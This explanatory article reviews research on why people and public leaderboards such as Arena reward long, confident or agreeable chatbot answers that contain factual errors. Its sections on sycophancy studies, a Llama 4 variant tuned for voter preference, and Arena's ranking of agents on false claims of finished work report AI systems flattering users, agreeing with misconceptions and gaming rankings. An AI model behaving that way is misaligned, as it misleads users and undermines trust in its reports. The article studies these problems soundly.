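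Assertive answers also tended to get higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. Hosking and colleagues don't claim that assertiveness caused the higher scores, because a better answer may also come across as more assertive. Annotators also preferred longer answers, until the answers became repetitive.

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations they showed to 179 people. Some explanations were long (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) and some were short (24 to 34 words). Other answers came with no explanation, only a statement of how sure the model was. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident when the explanation was long.

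The longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers calculated how often a person would rate a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, a difference small enough to be chance. Readers of the long explanations therefore became more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones.

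In the first experiment, where the models explained their answers in their usual style, the figure was 59 to 60%. It was 75 to 78% for the probabilities that the models assigned internally to their answers, but readers never saw those. People's confidence fell when an explanation began with "I am not sure", so they do notice doubt when a chatbot expresses it.

The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In these cases, readers' confidence followed the accuracy of the answers more closely, but the answers they chose were no more accurate. Like the readers who overruled the model, they could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know the correct one.

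Other features of style seem to work in a similar way. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people in the Penn State experiment trusted a chattier chatbot more even when its claims were false. Vidotto (2026), in *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth*, connects the appeal of fluent chatbots to a 1999 finding by the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz that people are more inclined to believe statements they can process easily.

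People rely on such cues more when checking gets harder. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had evaluators judge answers from several chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers. They also tended to blur separate criteria, such as correctness and relevance, much as Hosking's annotators did. The researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring forms between rounds, so difficulty may not be the only reason for these results.

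### Whether knowledge is enough

If ignorance were the whole problem, people who knew the subject would catch the errors. Knowledge certainly helps. Recchia and colleagues went back to data from a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model did better on hard questions than either did alone. The earlier researchers had credited strategies such as cross-examining the model. But on factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to get the answer right. (Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, which would produce the same pattern.)

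Some of the success could come from people following a simpler rule, which is to answer the question themselves if they know the answer and otherwise trust the model. This works only when people know things that the model doesn't. Recchia and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as models improve, because people will less often know the answers to the questions that the model gets wrong.

People can also miss errors because they don't use what they know when they need it. In the film experiments, some people accepted wrong answers to questions they would have got right on their own. A few would only have guessed correctly, but the others remembered the film and could have checked the chatbot's answer against their memory. They either accepted the answer anyway or asked the chatbot before trying to remember.

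Recchia and colleagues tried to get people to think before deferring to a model. They gave 192 people questions with two possible answers, on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants had to read GPT-4's arguments for both answers before they could talk to it freely. This made them more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong but gave no advantage overall. People who take the case against a right answer seriously will sometimes reject that answer, and GPT-4 was right three times as often as it was wrong.

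Specialists are not a perfect check either. On GPQA, people with the relevant training still got about a quarter of the questions wrong, even after flawed questions were excluded. That figure is for answering questions. Specialists might do better at judging someone else's answer, or worse if the answer is long and sounds confident. A developer who pays specialists to grade answers in their own field should get better judgements than Marta could give, but the specialists will still approve some wrong answers.

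## When have people chosen the answer with more mistakes?

To show that people picked the answer with more mistakes, researchers need two answers to the same question, a measure of the factual errors in each, and a record of the votes. Some well-known experiments lack one of these. Most date from 2023 or 2024 and used models that developers have since replaced, so they are better evidence of how people choose than of how often today's chatbots offer them a bad answer.

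### Long wrong answers against short right ones

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, controlled both the errors and the length of the answers. They chose 40 general questions, such as how best to deal with stress, and left out topics that require expertise, like mathematics and programming. GPT-4 wrote six versions of the answer to each question. One was correct, one had a minor factual error, one had about three minor factual errors, and one had about three major ones. The other two were factually correct but contained spelling or grammatical mistakes. It wrote each version at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50, which made 12 kinds of answer. The researchers then read all the answers and edited any that did not fit the intended kind.

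The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong figures. The major errors included bad advice, and some were obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a supposed blend of flute-playing and yoga.

A group of 377 American crowd workers made 5,280 comparisons between pairs of the answers. They could choose either answer or call a tie, and they had to wait 20 seconds before submitting. Another 20 people, whom the researchers call experts, judged a sample of 200 pairs and spent about two minutes on each. To qualify, they needed at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but no special knowledge of the topics.

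The researchers turned the votes into an Elo rating for each kind of answer. Among crowd workers, long answers with several major errors were rated 1025 and short correct answers 970. By the Elo formula, the long answers would be expected to beat the short ones about 58% of the time. Among experts, the ratings were 892 and 1029, so the long answers would be expected to win only about 31% of the time.

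These percentages count a tie as half a win. A score of 58% could mean 58 wins and 42 losses in 100 comparisons, or 38 wins, 40 ties and 22 losses. The table gives the first answer's score in other pairings, calculated the same way.

| First answer | Second answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, several major errors | Short, correct | 58% | 31% |
| Long, several minor errors | Short, correct | 59% | 49% |
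| Long, one minor error | Short, correct | 65% | 65% |
| Long, several major errors | Long, correct facts, bad grammar | 51% | 22% |
| Long, several major errors | Long, correct | 41% | 17% |

Both groups rated the long correct answer highest of all 12 kinds, so neither liked errors for their own sake. But they differed in how much they penalized errors. Compared with the long correct answer, crowd workers rated a correct answer half as long 121 points lower, but a long answer with several major errors only 66 points lower. Experts rated the short answer 133 points lower and the one with errors 270 points lower. A developer who collected votes from the crowd workers would therefore learn more about the answers' length than their accuracy.

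Even the experts favoured a long answer with one minor error over a short correct one. That may be sensible, since 100 words of mostly good advice with one invented name could help a reader more than half as much advice with no mistakes.

The experts' percentages are rough. Twelve kinds of answer make 66 pairings, so the experts' 200 votes come to about three per pairing. The 31% is inferred from how each kind of answer did against all the others, and a direct count would be almost meaningless. The crowd workers cast about 80 votes per pairing, but their preferences were weak. The ratings based on their votes all lay between 921 and 1091, close to the starting value of 1000, as happens when people often call a tie or disagree with one another. Agreement between the crowd workers and the experts was 0.08, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

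### Errors that the chatbot made by itself

Wu and Aji requested the errors they studied, but in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) studied errors that ChatGPT made unprompted. They gave the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. They checked its answers against the accepted human answers and other sources such as official documentation. About 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained some incorrect information.

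Twelve programmers, 11 of them students, then compared ChatGPT's answers with the human ones on up to eight of the questions. They had 20 minutes and completed about five questions each. They could search the web and run the code but could not look on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT.

The participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT's 35%. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% contained misinformation. They failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time, so they detected about 61%. That is higher than most rates in earlier experiments, probably because these participants had relevant training and could test the code.

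The 77% largely reflects how often ChatGPT was wrong. It had answered five of the eight questions (62.5%) wrongly, so picking among its answers at random would have produced about that share of wrong answers, assuming that each question came up equally often. The programmers chose ChatGPT in about 20 of their 56 comparisons. About 15 of those choices went to a wrong answer, compared with the 12 or so expected from random picking. Three extra choices among 12 programmers are too few to show that they were more drawn to wrong answers than to correct ones.

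A more useful figure is the share of all comparisons in which a programmer chose a faulty answer over the accepted human one, which was about 15 of 56, or just over a quarter. Most votes went to the human answers, and on average the programmers rated those as clearly more correct (4.41 out of 5, against 3.21 for the model's). The sample was tiny and the model is long out of date, so neither the 52% nor the 77% can be used to predict what programmers would choose today.

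Two more cases come from real conversations that Coelho and Hale checked for *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*. They sampled 50 from PRISM, a collection of conversations between language models and people from 75 countries. Only 12 of the 50 contained factual claims to check, and in two of those the user picked the option with the most mistakes. That is not negligible, but the sample is too small to estimate a rate.

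The people in PRISM had also described how an AI should behave. They asked for truthfulness most often, mentioning it in 49% of the 1,500 responses. Coelho and Hale point out that such people could still make a model less truthful through their votes.

### The right style with the wrong facts

Raters can also give a whole model too much credit. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether small, openly available models could match ChatGPT by training on its answers. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. They judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. At first, the researchers were also surprised by the quality of the answers.

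*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* used Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that Wikipedia can answer, to test models trained to imitate ChatGPT. The largest model answered 20% correctly before training on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations and 15% afterwards, while ChatGPT answered 31% correctly. The same kind of training raised the share of answers with an authoritative tone from 57% to 98%, equal to ChatGPT's share. In one example, a user asked how one method of training AI improves on another. The imitator's answer was laid out much like ChatGPT's, with an overview, a neat list of differences and a summary, but its content was completely wrong.

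This evidence about preference is weaker than it first appears. The 70% includes ties. The crowd workers did not judge the answers to the factual test, and nobody counted the errors in the answers they did judge, so some of the answers they liked may have been accurate. The experiment does show that crowd workers can keep rating a model about as highly as a much better one even as it loses factual knowledge.

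*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) found a similar mismatch in search engines that write an answer and cite sources for it. The more useful people found the answers, the less accurate the citations tended to be. An inaccurate citation is not the same as a factual error, because the statement may be true even if the cited page does not support it. But readers cannot use that page to confirm the statement.

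### Answers that agree with a mistaken user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that sound can travel through a vacuum, and imagined a user who states one and asks the chatbot to comment. One answer corrected the user and explained the mistake, while the other agreed with the user as convincingly as possible. Five crowd workers without internet access voted on each pair.

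The crowd workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers had sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty using the probability the model Claude 2 gave to each one being true, with a higher probability meaning a harder misconception.

Two features of the experiment pull in opposite directions. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive, because the researchers had a model write 4,096 versions of each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. That would make people vote for the false answer more often than they would in ordinary use. On the other hand, the voters did not hold the mistaken belief themselves. A user who does hold it has more reason to like hearing that it is correct. (The paper also contains two striking percentages, 95% and 45%, which are easy to take for votes by people. They describe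 how often Claude 2's reward model favoured the agreeing answer, first over a bare correction and then, for the hardest misconceptions, over a correction with an explanation.)

In real votes, people seldom choose simply between truth and agreement. Sharma and colleagues also analysed 15,000 comparisons from data Anthropic had used to train models to be helpful. GPT-4 labelled which answer in each pair was more truthful, more polite, better written and so on, and the researchers estimated how much each quality affected an answer's chance of being chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no single quality changed that chance by more than about six percentage points, and being more truthful also helped.

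A newer analysis further weakens the case against these votes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) covers the same collection and two others, including votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and takes into account whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the effect varied between collections. The largest margins often came when agreement was appropriate. Preferring an answer that agrees with a true statement is not a mistake, so counting every preferred answer that agreed with the user overstates how often people chose a false one.

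Experiments with more recent chatbots have found that people like agreeable ones, though these experiments did not measure factual errors. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave 200 people one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini and asked them to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement, one had no special instructions, and two were told to be supportive, one of them to the point of abandoning the facts.

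People rated the accuracy-first version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most sycophantic version 4.47. They were also less satisfied with the accuracy-first version than with the ordinary version (3.76 against 4.41) and trusted it less. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions. The accuracy-first version finished with 82% of its answers right, the ordinary version with 60% and the most sycophantic with 9%.

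Nobody in the study chose between a true answer and a false one, so the ratings do not show that people preferred less accurate answers. The conversations were about matters of opinion, each person met only one version, and accuracy was measured on a test that the participants never saw. The accuracy-first version may also have seemed cold. Naveed and Fain did not vary warmth and agreement separately, and they say they cannot tell which of them lowered the ratings. The two sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users a good deal.

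Two other studies have the same limit, because they were about personal conversations and advice, where an answer can be bad for someone without containing a false statement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to three chatbots and chose the one they would most like to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality than other responses.

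### When people know which answer is false

In most of these experiments, people had to find the errors themselves, but in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) told participants what was wrong. They ran four experiments with a total of 300 American crowd workers, who chose one ChatGPT response from each of five pairs.

In the first experiment, both responses in a pair had the same words. One showed true statements in bold and underlined, and false ones in grey and crossed out. The other was plain text. People preferred the plain version in 223 of 370 choices, or 60% (61% in the paper's abstract). Both versions contained the same falsehoods, so people were choosing whether to have them marked. In their comments, people said that the marked version was more convenient for checking facts and that the plain one looked neater.

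The second experiment gave people a reason to want the marks. After choosing a version, they had to say whether a sentence from it was true, false or not a factual claim, and if they answered wrong, they had to wait 30 seconds. The share who preferred the plain version fell to 51%, which is no different from an even split. Such a small penalty removed the preference, which suggests that it was mostly a matter of taste.

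The other two experiments did involve a choice about truth, using questions about events too recent for ChatGPT to have information on. One response warned that ChatGPT might not have the information, and the other gave a confident false answer. The instructions stated that one of the two contained false information, so anyone who read them could tell that it was the confident one. People still chose the false response 69.6% of the time. In another group, who also had to answer a question about a sentence afterwards, the figure was 68%. The extra question probably made little difference because people already knew which response was false and could answer it easily.

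These figures are hard to apply to ordinary users for several reasons. The participants had not asked the questions and had no use for the answers. They earned 50 cents for about three minutes' work, and may have taken "prefer" to mean little more than "looks more like an answer". Readers also find little to like in an admission of ignorance, and Hosking and colleagues' annotators disliked refusals too.

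Some of the data are also odd. In the last experiment, participants rated the statement that ChatGPT should provide only accurate information 4.8 out of 5 on average, and the statement that it should provide information even if it is incorrect 1.25. Yet they had chosen the false response about two-thirds of the time. People with a bachelor's degree chose it 76% of the time, while the few with more education chose it 16% of the time and the few with less chose it 10% of the time, a pattern with no obvious explanation. In the third experiment, a table that splits the choices by gender has the true and false labels reversed, probably by mistake, since the text, the statistical test and another table all show that participants chose the false response more often.

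### Unseen, outweighed or wanted

Someone who votes for the answer with more mistakes may not have noticed them, may have noticed them and still thought the answer better overall, or may have known the answer was false and wanted it anyway. The vote looks the same in all three cases, so telling them apart depends on what else the researchers asked.

Most of the votes for worse answers probably came from people who had not seen the errors. Wu and Aji provide the best evidence for this, because they had people judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. If crowd workers had noticed the major errors but cared more about length, they should still have rated the faulty answers much lower for accuracy. Among the short answers, those with several major errors got an accuracy rating of 955 and the correct ones got 963, so the correct answer would win about 51% of the time. Length cannot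 explain this, since both answers were short, and neither can a taste for detail or good writing.

Readers did not need specialist knowledge to spot some of those errors, such as the claim that ten cups of coffee a day relieve stress, so some of the crowd workers may have skimmed the answers or not read them at all. Readers can also miss errors they are looking for. In a pilot for *Is That Clear?* (2026), 21 people each evaluated three responses, one of which contained a planted factual error, and only one person identified it.

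The votes on misconceptions fit the same explanation. Crowd workers voted for the truth less reliably on the harder misconceptions, where it was more difficult to tell which answer was true. If they had simply preferred answers that agreed with the misconception, its difficulty should have made little difference.

Some people miss an error because they already believe the false claim. One PRISM user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and regarded the correct replies as propaganda. That person did not knowingly prefer a falsehood, but just pointing out the error probably would not change their vote. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it invented something. Both users had firm views on their subject, but only the comics expert was a reliable judge of the answers.

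It is harder to find clear cases of people who saw an error and judged that other qualities outweighed it. The plainest example comes from a language model. Wu and Aji also used GPT-4 as an LLM judge, having it compare the answers in place of a person and explain its choices. It sometimes pointed out factual errors in a long answer and still ranked that answer above a short correct one.

The experts who favoured a long answer with one minor error may have made the same trade. But when they judged accuracy alone, the ratings still implied a 57% chance that the long answer would beat the short correct one. If they had spotted the error and forgiven it, the short answer should have won on accuracy, so some of them must have missed the error or let the extra detail influence their view of the facts.

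The programmers' interviews are just as mixed. When asked why they had preferred ChatGPT's wrong answers, they mentioned how comprehensive and well written the answers were. One said of ChatGPT's style, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". This suggests that these qualities outweighed the errors. Yet 7 of the 12 also said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions had made them think wrong answers were correct, so the same qualities had also hidden errors. Kabir and colleagues do not report how many of the preferred wrong answers the programmers had already marked as wrong, which would have separated the two explanations.

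Voting for an answer that contains an error can still be reasonable if the answer's strengths outweigh the error. If Marta had to choose between a safe canning recipe that gives the wrong date for the invention of the jar and a vague recipe with no false statements, she would do well to pick the one with the error.

Only Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues come close to showing that people knowingly preferred a false answer. In their last experiment, 85% of those who chose the false response then correctly judged whether a sentence in it was true. Guessing would have given 50%, so most of them apparently understood what they were choosing. But they could choose only between a confident false response and one that admitted not knowing the answer. They were not offered the true answer, and their choice had no consequences.

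## Do public votes on chatbots reward wrong answers?

Wrong answers win some public votes, and the votes as a whole are a poor guide to which chatbots get their facts right. Most of the evidence comes from Arena, the voting site that Berkeley researchers launched in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later called LMArena. Arena (2026) reports more than 82 million votes. Unlike the participants in most of the experiments so far, its voters are unpaid and ask their own questions.

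### From a question to a ranking

On Arena, a visitor types a question and gets two answers side by side, labelled Model A and Model B. She can continue the conversation before she picks a winner, calls a tie or rejects both answers. Arena hides the models' names until she votes, so she cannot judge a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out. Visitors can also pick two named models to compare, but Arena leaves those votes out of the public ranking.

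Arena then uses the Bradley–Terry formula to find the ratings that best fit all the votes. Beating a strong model therefore raises a rating more than beating a weak one. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

Visitors to Arena can vote without checking either answer. If Marta had asked her question about green beans there, her vote for the boiling-water recipe would have counted as much as a food scientist's vote against it.

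### A review that disputed half the votes

Surge AI, a company that sells the work of paid annotators, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It published two examples in which a false answer won. In one, the winning answer placed a line of Dorothy's from *The Wizard of Oz* at her first sight of the Emerald City, while the losing answer correctly placed it at her arrival in Oz.

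The other example was about cake pans. The winning answer claimed that a round 9-inch pan is the same size as a rectangular 9-by-13-inch pan, while the losing answer explained that the pans hold different amounts. The round pan covers about 64 square inches (π × 4.5²), and the rectangular one covers 117 (9 × 13). A cook following the winning answer who poured the batter for the larger pan into the smaller one would fill it almost twice as deep.

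In these cases, voters clearly chose a factual error over a correct answer. The 52% figure is much weaker evidence. Surge AI has a commercial interest in the result, since developers who distrust free votes may pay for annotators. A reviewer can also disagree with a vote without finding a factual error, because many people ask chatbots for a poem or a travel plan, and two careful readers can easily prefer different ones.

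Surge AI does not explain how it chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them, how it treated ties or how many of the disagreements were about facts. It also gives no measurements to support its claim that voters skim for two seconds. Two people choosing between two answers by coin toss would disagree half the time, so a 52% disagreement rate would make the votes about as informative as coin tosses. Other reviews have found much less disagreement.

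### How often voters agree with people who check

Arena's founders tested the quality of its votes in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). They had Berkeley graduate students judge the answers from 160 randomly chosen contests between GPT-4-Turbo and weaker models. The students did not know which model had written which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and typically spent three to five minutes on each pair.

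Voters agreed with individual students 73 to 83% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 79 to 90% of the time. Some disagreement is inevitable on questions with no single right answer. But Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the two ranges to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

The agreement rates look more impressive than they are because GPT-4-Turbo was much better than its opponents. The students preferred it in 82.5 to 89.4% of contests, depending on the student and the opponent. Someone who always voted for GPT-4-Turbo would have agreed with the students about that often, and in every comparison more often than the real voters did. The exact figures depend on how the researchers counted ties. The voters did not know which answer was GPT-4-Turbo's, so they deserve some credit for usually choosing it.

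The voters also ranked the models in the right order, but underestimated the gap between them. GPT-4-Turbo beat Llama-2-13B in 81% of the voters' choices and about 88% of the students'. These rates correspond to Elo leads of roughly 250 points among voters and 350 among students. Missed errors did not change the winner here, but they could when two models are closer in quality.

A later check found lower agreement between experts and voters. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) had three experts judge 100 votes on chatbots that search the web. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the voters 68% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The researchers warn against treating the experts' choices as correct, because only the person who asked a question knows exactly what she wanted.

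Arena makes a similar case for its voters. They are unpaid, they judge answers to questions that interest them, some are experts in the subject, and nobody presses them to vote if they are unsure. These are good reasons to trust their opinion on whether an answer was useful, but weaker reasons to trust them on facts.

In November 2025, Arena tried to separate out the voters who know more by introducing a ranking based only on the hardest prompts from expert users. According to LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were almost level in the general ranking, at 1460 and 1465. In the expert ranking, Opus scored 1545 and Grok 1440, so Opus would be expected to beat Grok about 65% of the time. The experts' questions were also harder, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the voters' knowledge. Arena didn't ask the experts to check facts either,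 though they probably caught more errors in their own fields.

### A chatbot tuned for the voters

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced that it had scored 1417 on LMArena, enough for second place. The programmer Simon Willison reported the ranking, then corrected himself. He had missed that the score belonged to "an experimental chat version" rather than the released model, as he explains in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*.

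A Meta spokesperson described the experimental model as "a chat optimized version" that also performed well on LMArena, according to AI News. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta had not interpreted LMArena's policy as LMArena expected. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests and added the released version to the site. That version ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

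A developer can evidently gain a lot by tuning a model to voters' tastes. But nobody published a count of factual errors in the two versions, so the episode doesn't show that the popular one was less accurate. In Surge AI's example, the popular version replied to "what time is it?" with bulleted options, bold text and emojis but no answer, which is irritating but not false.

Meta had also tested many versions in private. Willison's *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) reports that researchers, some of whom had entered their own models, identified 27 private Meta variants from the period before Llama 4's release. If a developer tests that many and publishes only the best score, some of that score will be luck.

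Arena replied that luck adds little, about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that even this disappears as new votes come in. That answers only part of the criticism, because a developer who tests 27 variants can also learn which style voters like best. New votes will not remove that advantage, since voters really do prefer the style. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, LMArena's operators wrote that if testing helps developers adapt models to the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". They may be right about tone and layout, but the benefit for factual accuracy depends on whether those people can tell which answer is true.

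Arena still lets developers test several unreleased variants. But a developer who wants a score on the leaderboard at an early public release must now confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can be tested again.

### What style control can remove

In August 2024 the site introduced "style control", an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how it works. They add terms for style to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length alone, it becomes

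P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B) + γ × d)))

Here s(A) and s(B) are the models' scores, and d is the difference in length divided by the combined length. If A's answer has 300 words and B's has 100, d is 200 / 400, or 0.5. γ measures how strongly voters favour longer answers, and the calculation estimates both γ and the scores from the votes. The full version has similar terms for headings, bold text and lists.

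Suppose model A always writes the longer answer and wins 60% of its contests with B. If extra length alone would win 60% of such contests, as estimated from all the votes, the adjustment gives the two models equal scores. The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Length had a far larger effect than any formatting feature. Arena has since also developed an adjustment for the sentiment of an answer.

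Style control can remove the advantage a model gets from writing longer answers, but it can't make up for what voters don't know. If a true answer and a false one have the same length and layout, the style difference d is zero and the adjustment does nothing. Wu and Aji's short answers were close to this case, and the crowd workers mostly missed the errors in them. When people can't tell which of two answers is true, their votes may split evenly, and an even split doesn't show which answer was right.

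Style control can also remove credit for real quality. A longer answer to a reasoning question may be better because it explains the steps, but the adjustment would attribute some of voters' preference for it to length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which arises because they analysed existing votes rather than varying answer length in an experiment.

### Citations that do not support the claim

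Between March and May 2025, Miroyan and colleagues collected 12,652 votes on Search Arena, the part of the site for chatbots that search the web. This let them study citations, which are supposed to help with accuracy. People tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, the researchers also used a language model to split the answers into claims and compare each claim with the web page cited for it.

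They then estimated how each kind of citation was related to the votes. The coefficient was 0.285 for citations that supported the claim and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. In the Bradley–Terry formula, either figure means that one more unit on the researchers' scale would raise an otherwise equal answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, which is what would happen if most voters never opened the links.

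A poor citation does not make a claim false, so these votes did not necessarily go to answers with factual errors. The results are also correlations, so answers with many irrelevant citations may have won votes for other qualities. But citations can help voters catch errors only if voters read them, and there is little sign here that they did.

The pattern is not universal. On SciArena, a similar site for questions about scientific literature, voters clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly matched to the claims (*SciArena*, 2025). Length affected votes less than half as much as it did on Search Arena. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that SciArena's voters slightly preferred answers with fewer citations, as long as the citations were more varied. People who use a site to ask about research papers probably know and care more about citations than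 the average visitor to Search Arena.

### How few votes can change the ranking

Some voters are bored or click at random, so their votes have nothing to do with the answers. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal estimated the effect of such votes by replacing 10% of about 55,000 real Chatbot Arena votes with random choices and recalculating the positions of three models. Llama-2-13b rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7b fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b stayed 21st. The researchers chose 10% for illustration and say there is no way to estimate the true share of careless votes.

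Random votes are in some ways less of a problem than votes from people who miss errors. Random mistakes favour no particular model, so they tend to cancel out as more votes come in. People who can't judge the facts often share a preference for the longer or more confident answer, so more of their votes would make the ranking more precise but not more accurate.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal could change the leader. Removing two of the 57,477 votes made two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. In both votes, one of the GPT-4 versions had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Tamara Broderick, the senior researcher, told MIT News that the voters may have clicked the wrong button, not paid attention or not known which answer was better.

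The researchers searched for the two most influential votes. Removing two at random would almost certainly have changed nothing, so the result does not mean that two careless voters can usually decide the ranking. The leaders were also two versions of the same model with nearly equal scores, so it matters little which came first. Huang and colleagues ran the same test on basketball results and found that removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games would change the top team, but this does not suggest that the games were scored carelessly.

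A ranking based on expert judgements was harder to overturn. In MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators, the researchers had to remove 92 of 3,355 judgements to change the leader. The use of experts may partly explain this, but MT-bench also compared only six models, which makes a near tie at the top less likely. Arena now shows a range of plausible positions beside each model's rank, so readers can see when the order is uncertain.

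### Checking the facts separately

Arena acknowledges that votes may not reflect factual accuracy and that checking claims by hand is slow, so in July 2026 it introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with automated fact-checking.

The system takes a random sample of contests and extracts the claims in each answer that can be checked on the web. AI agents then search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison. An answer with no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are true overall and beats one whose claims are false.

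Arena has checked more than 2 million claims this way. Ordinary chatbot answers made an average of five claims each, and about 87% of those claims were true, or roughly two false claims for every three answers. Answers from chatbots that search the web were slightly more accurate per claim, at 89%, but made nearly twice as many claims, so they contained about one false claim each. Many of these errors may be trivial, since Arena calls its own checks "very pedantic".

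Models that voters liked more were only slightly more factual on average. Arena calls the two measures "largely orthogonal", or almost unrelated. For example, voters generally preferred Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's newest models were generally more factual. So the votes do not systematically reward false answers, but a developer could learn very little from them about which of two models makes fewer errors.

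Some of the mismatch is reasonable. An answer with nine true claims and one false one scores lower on factual accuracy than an answer with only two claims, both true, but it may be far more useful. A chatbot that refuses every question makes no factual errors, but voters are right to dislike it. The comparison is also between whole models, so it does not show how often voters chose the less accurate of two answers.

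The fact-checking helps explain the expert ranking. Arena found that the Grok 4.1 models were much less factual than an earlier Grok, and that Claude Opus 4.5 was the most factual Opus model until version 4.8. General voters had rated Grok 4.1 and Opus 4.5 almost equally, but experts had strongly preferred Opus. One pair of models is not much evidence, but the result is consistent with experts catching errors that other voters miss.

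In the combined ranking, votes count for 75% and fact-checks for 25%. Arena chose these weights so that neither an inaccurate model nor an accurate but unhelpful one could reach the top. But visitors have to switch this ranking on. The standard leaderboard uses preference alone, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), and Arena announced no change in its updates through late October.

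Arena has made other changes since. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in May it began correcting for a tendency to favour the answer on the left in one type of contest, and in October it added a ranking of AI agents that measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims of having finished work. But Arena has also extended the influence of ordinary votes. Since July 30, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026), it has been ranking models with a reward model trained on past votes, which can score a new chatbot before anyone has voted on it.

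## What does a model learn from raters who miss errors?

A model trained on people's votes learns to write the kind of answer they choose. When people miss an error and vote for the wrong answer, that vote looks like any other in the data, so training treats the wrong answer as the better one.

Developers want correct answers, but they collect people's approval and train on scores from a reward model. How often people approve an answer can differ from whether it is correct, because people miss errors. The score can differ from the approval rate, because the reward model learns from a limited sample of votes. Improving the reward model makes it predict approval more accurately, but doesn't correct for the errors people missed.

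### How a missed error earns a higher score

Take Marta's two answers about green beans, the plain correct one and the polished wrong one, and suppose a developer shows them to a large number of people. A share d of these people see that boiling won't make the beans safe, and all of them vote for the correct answer. The rest miss the error and pick the polished answer with probability q. The correct answer then wins with probability

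P(correct answer wins) = d + (1 − d)(1 − q)

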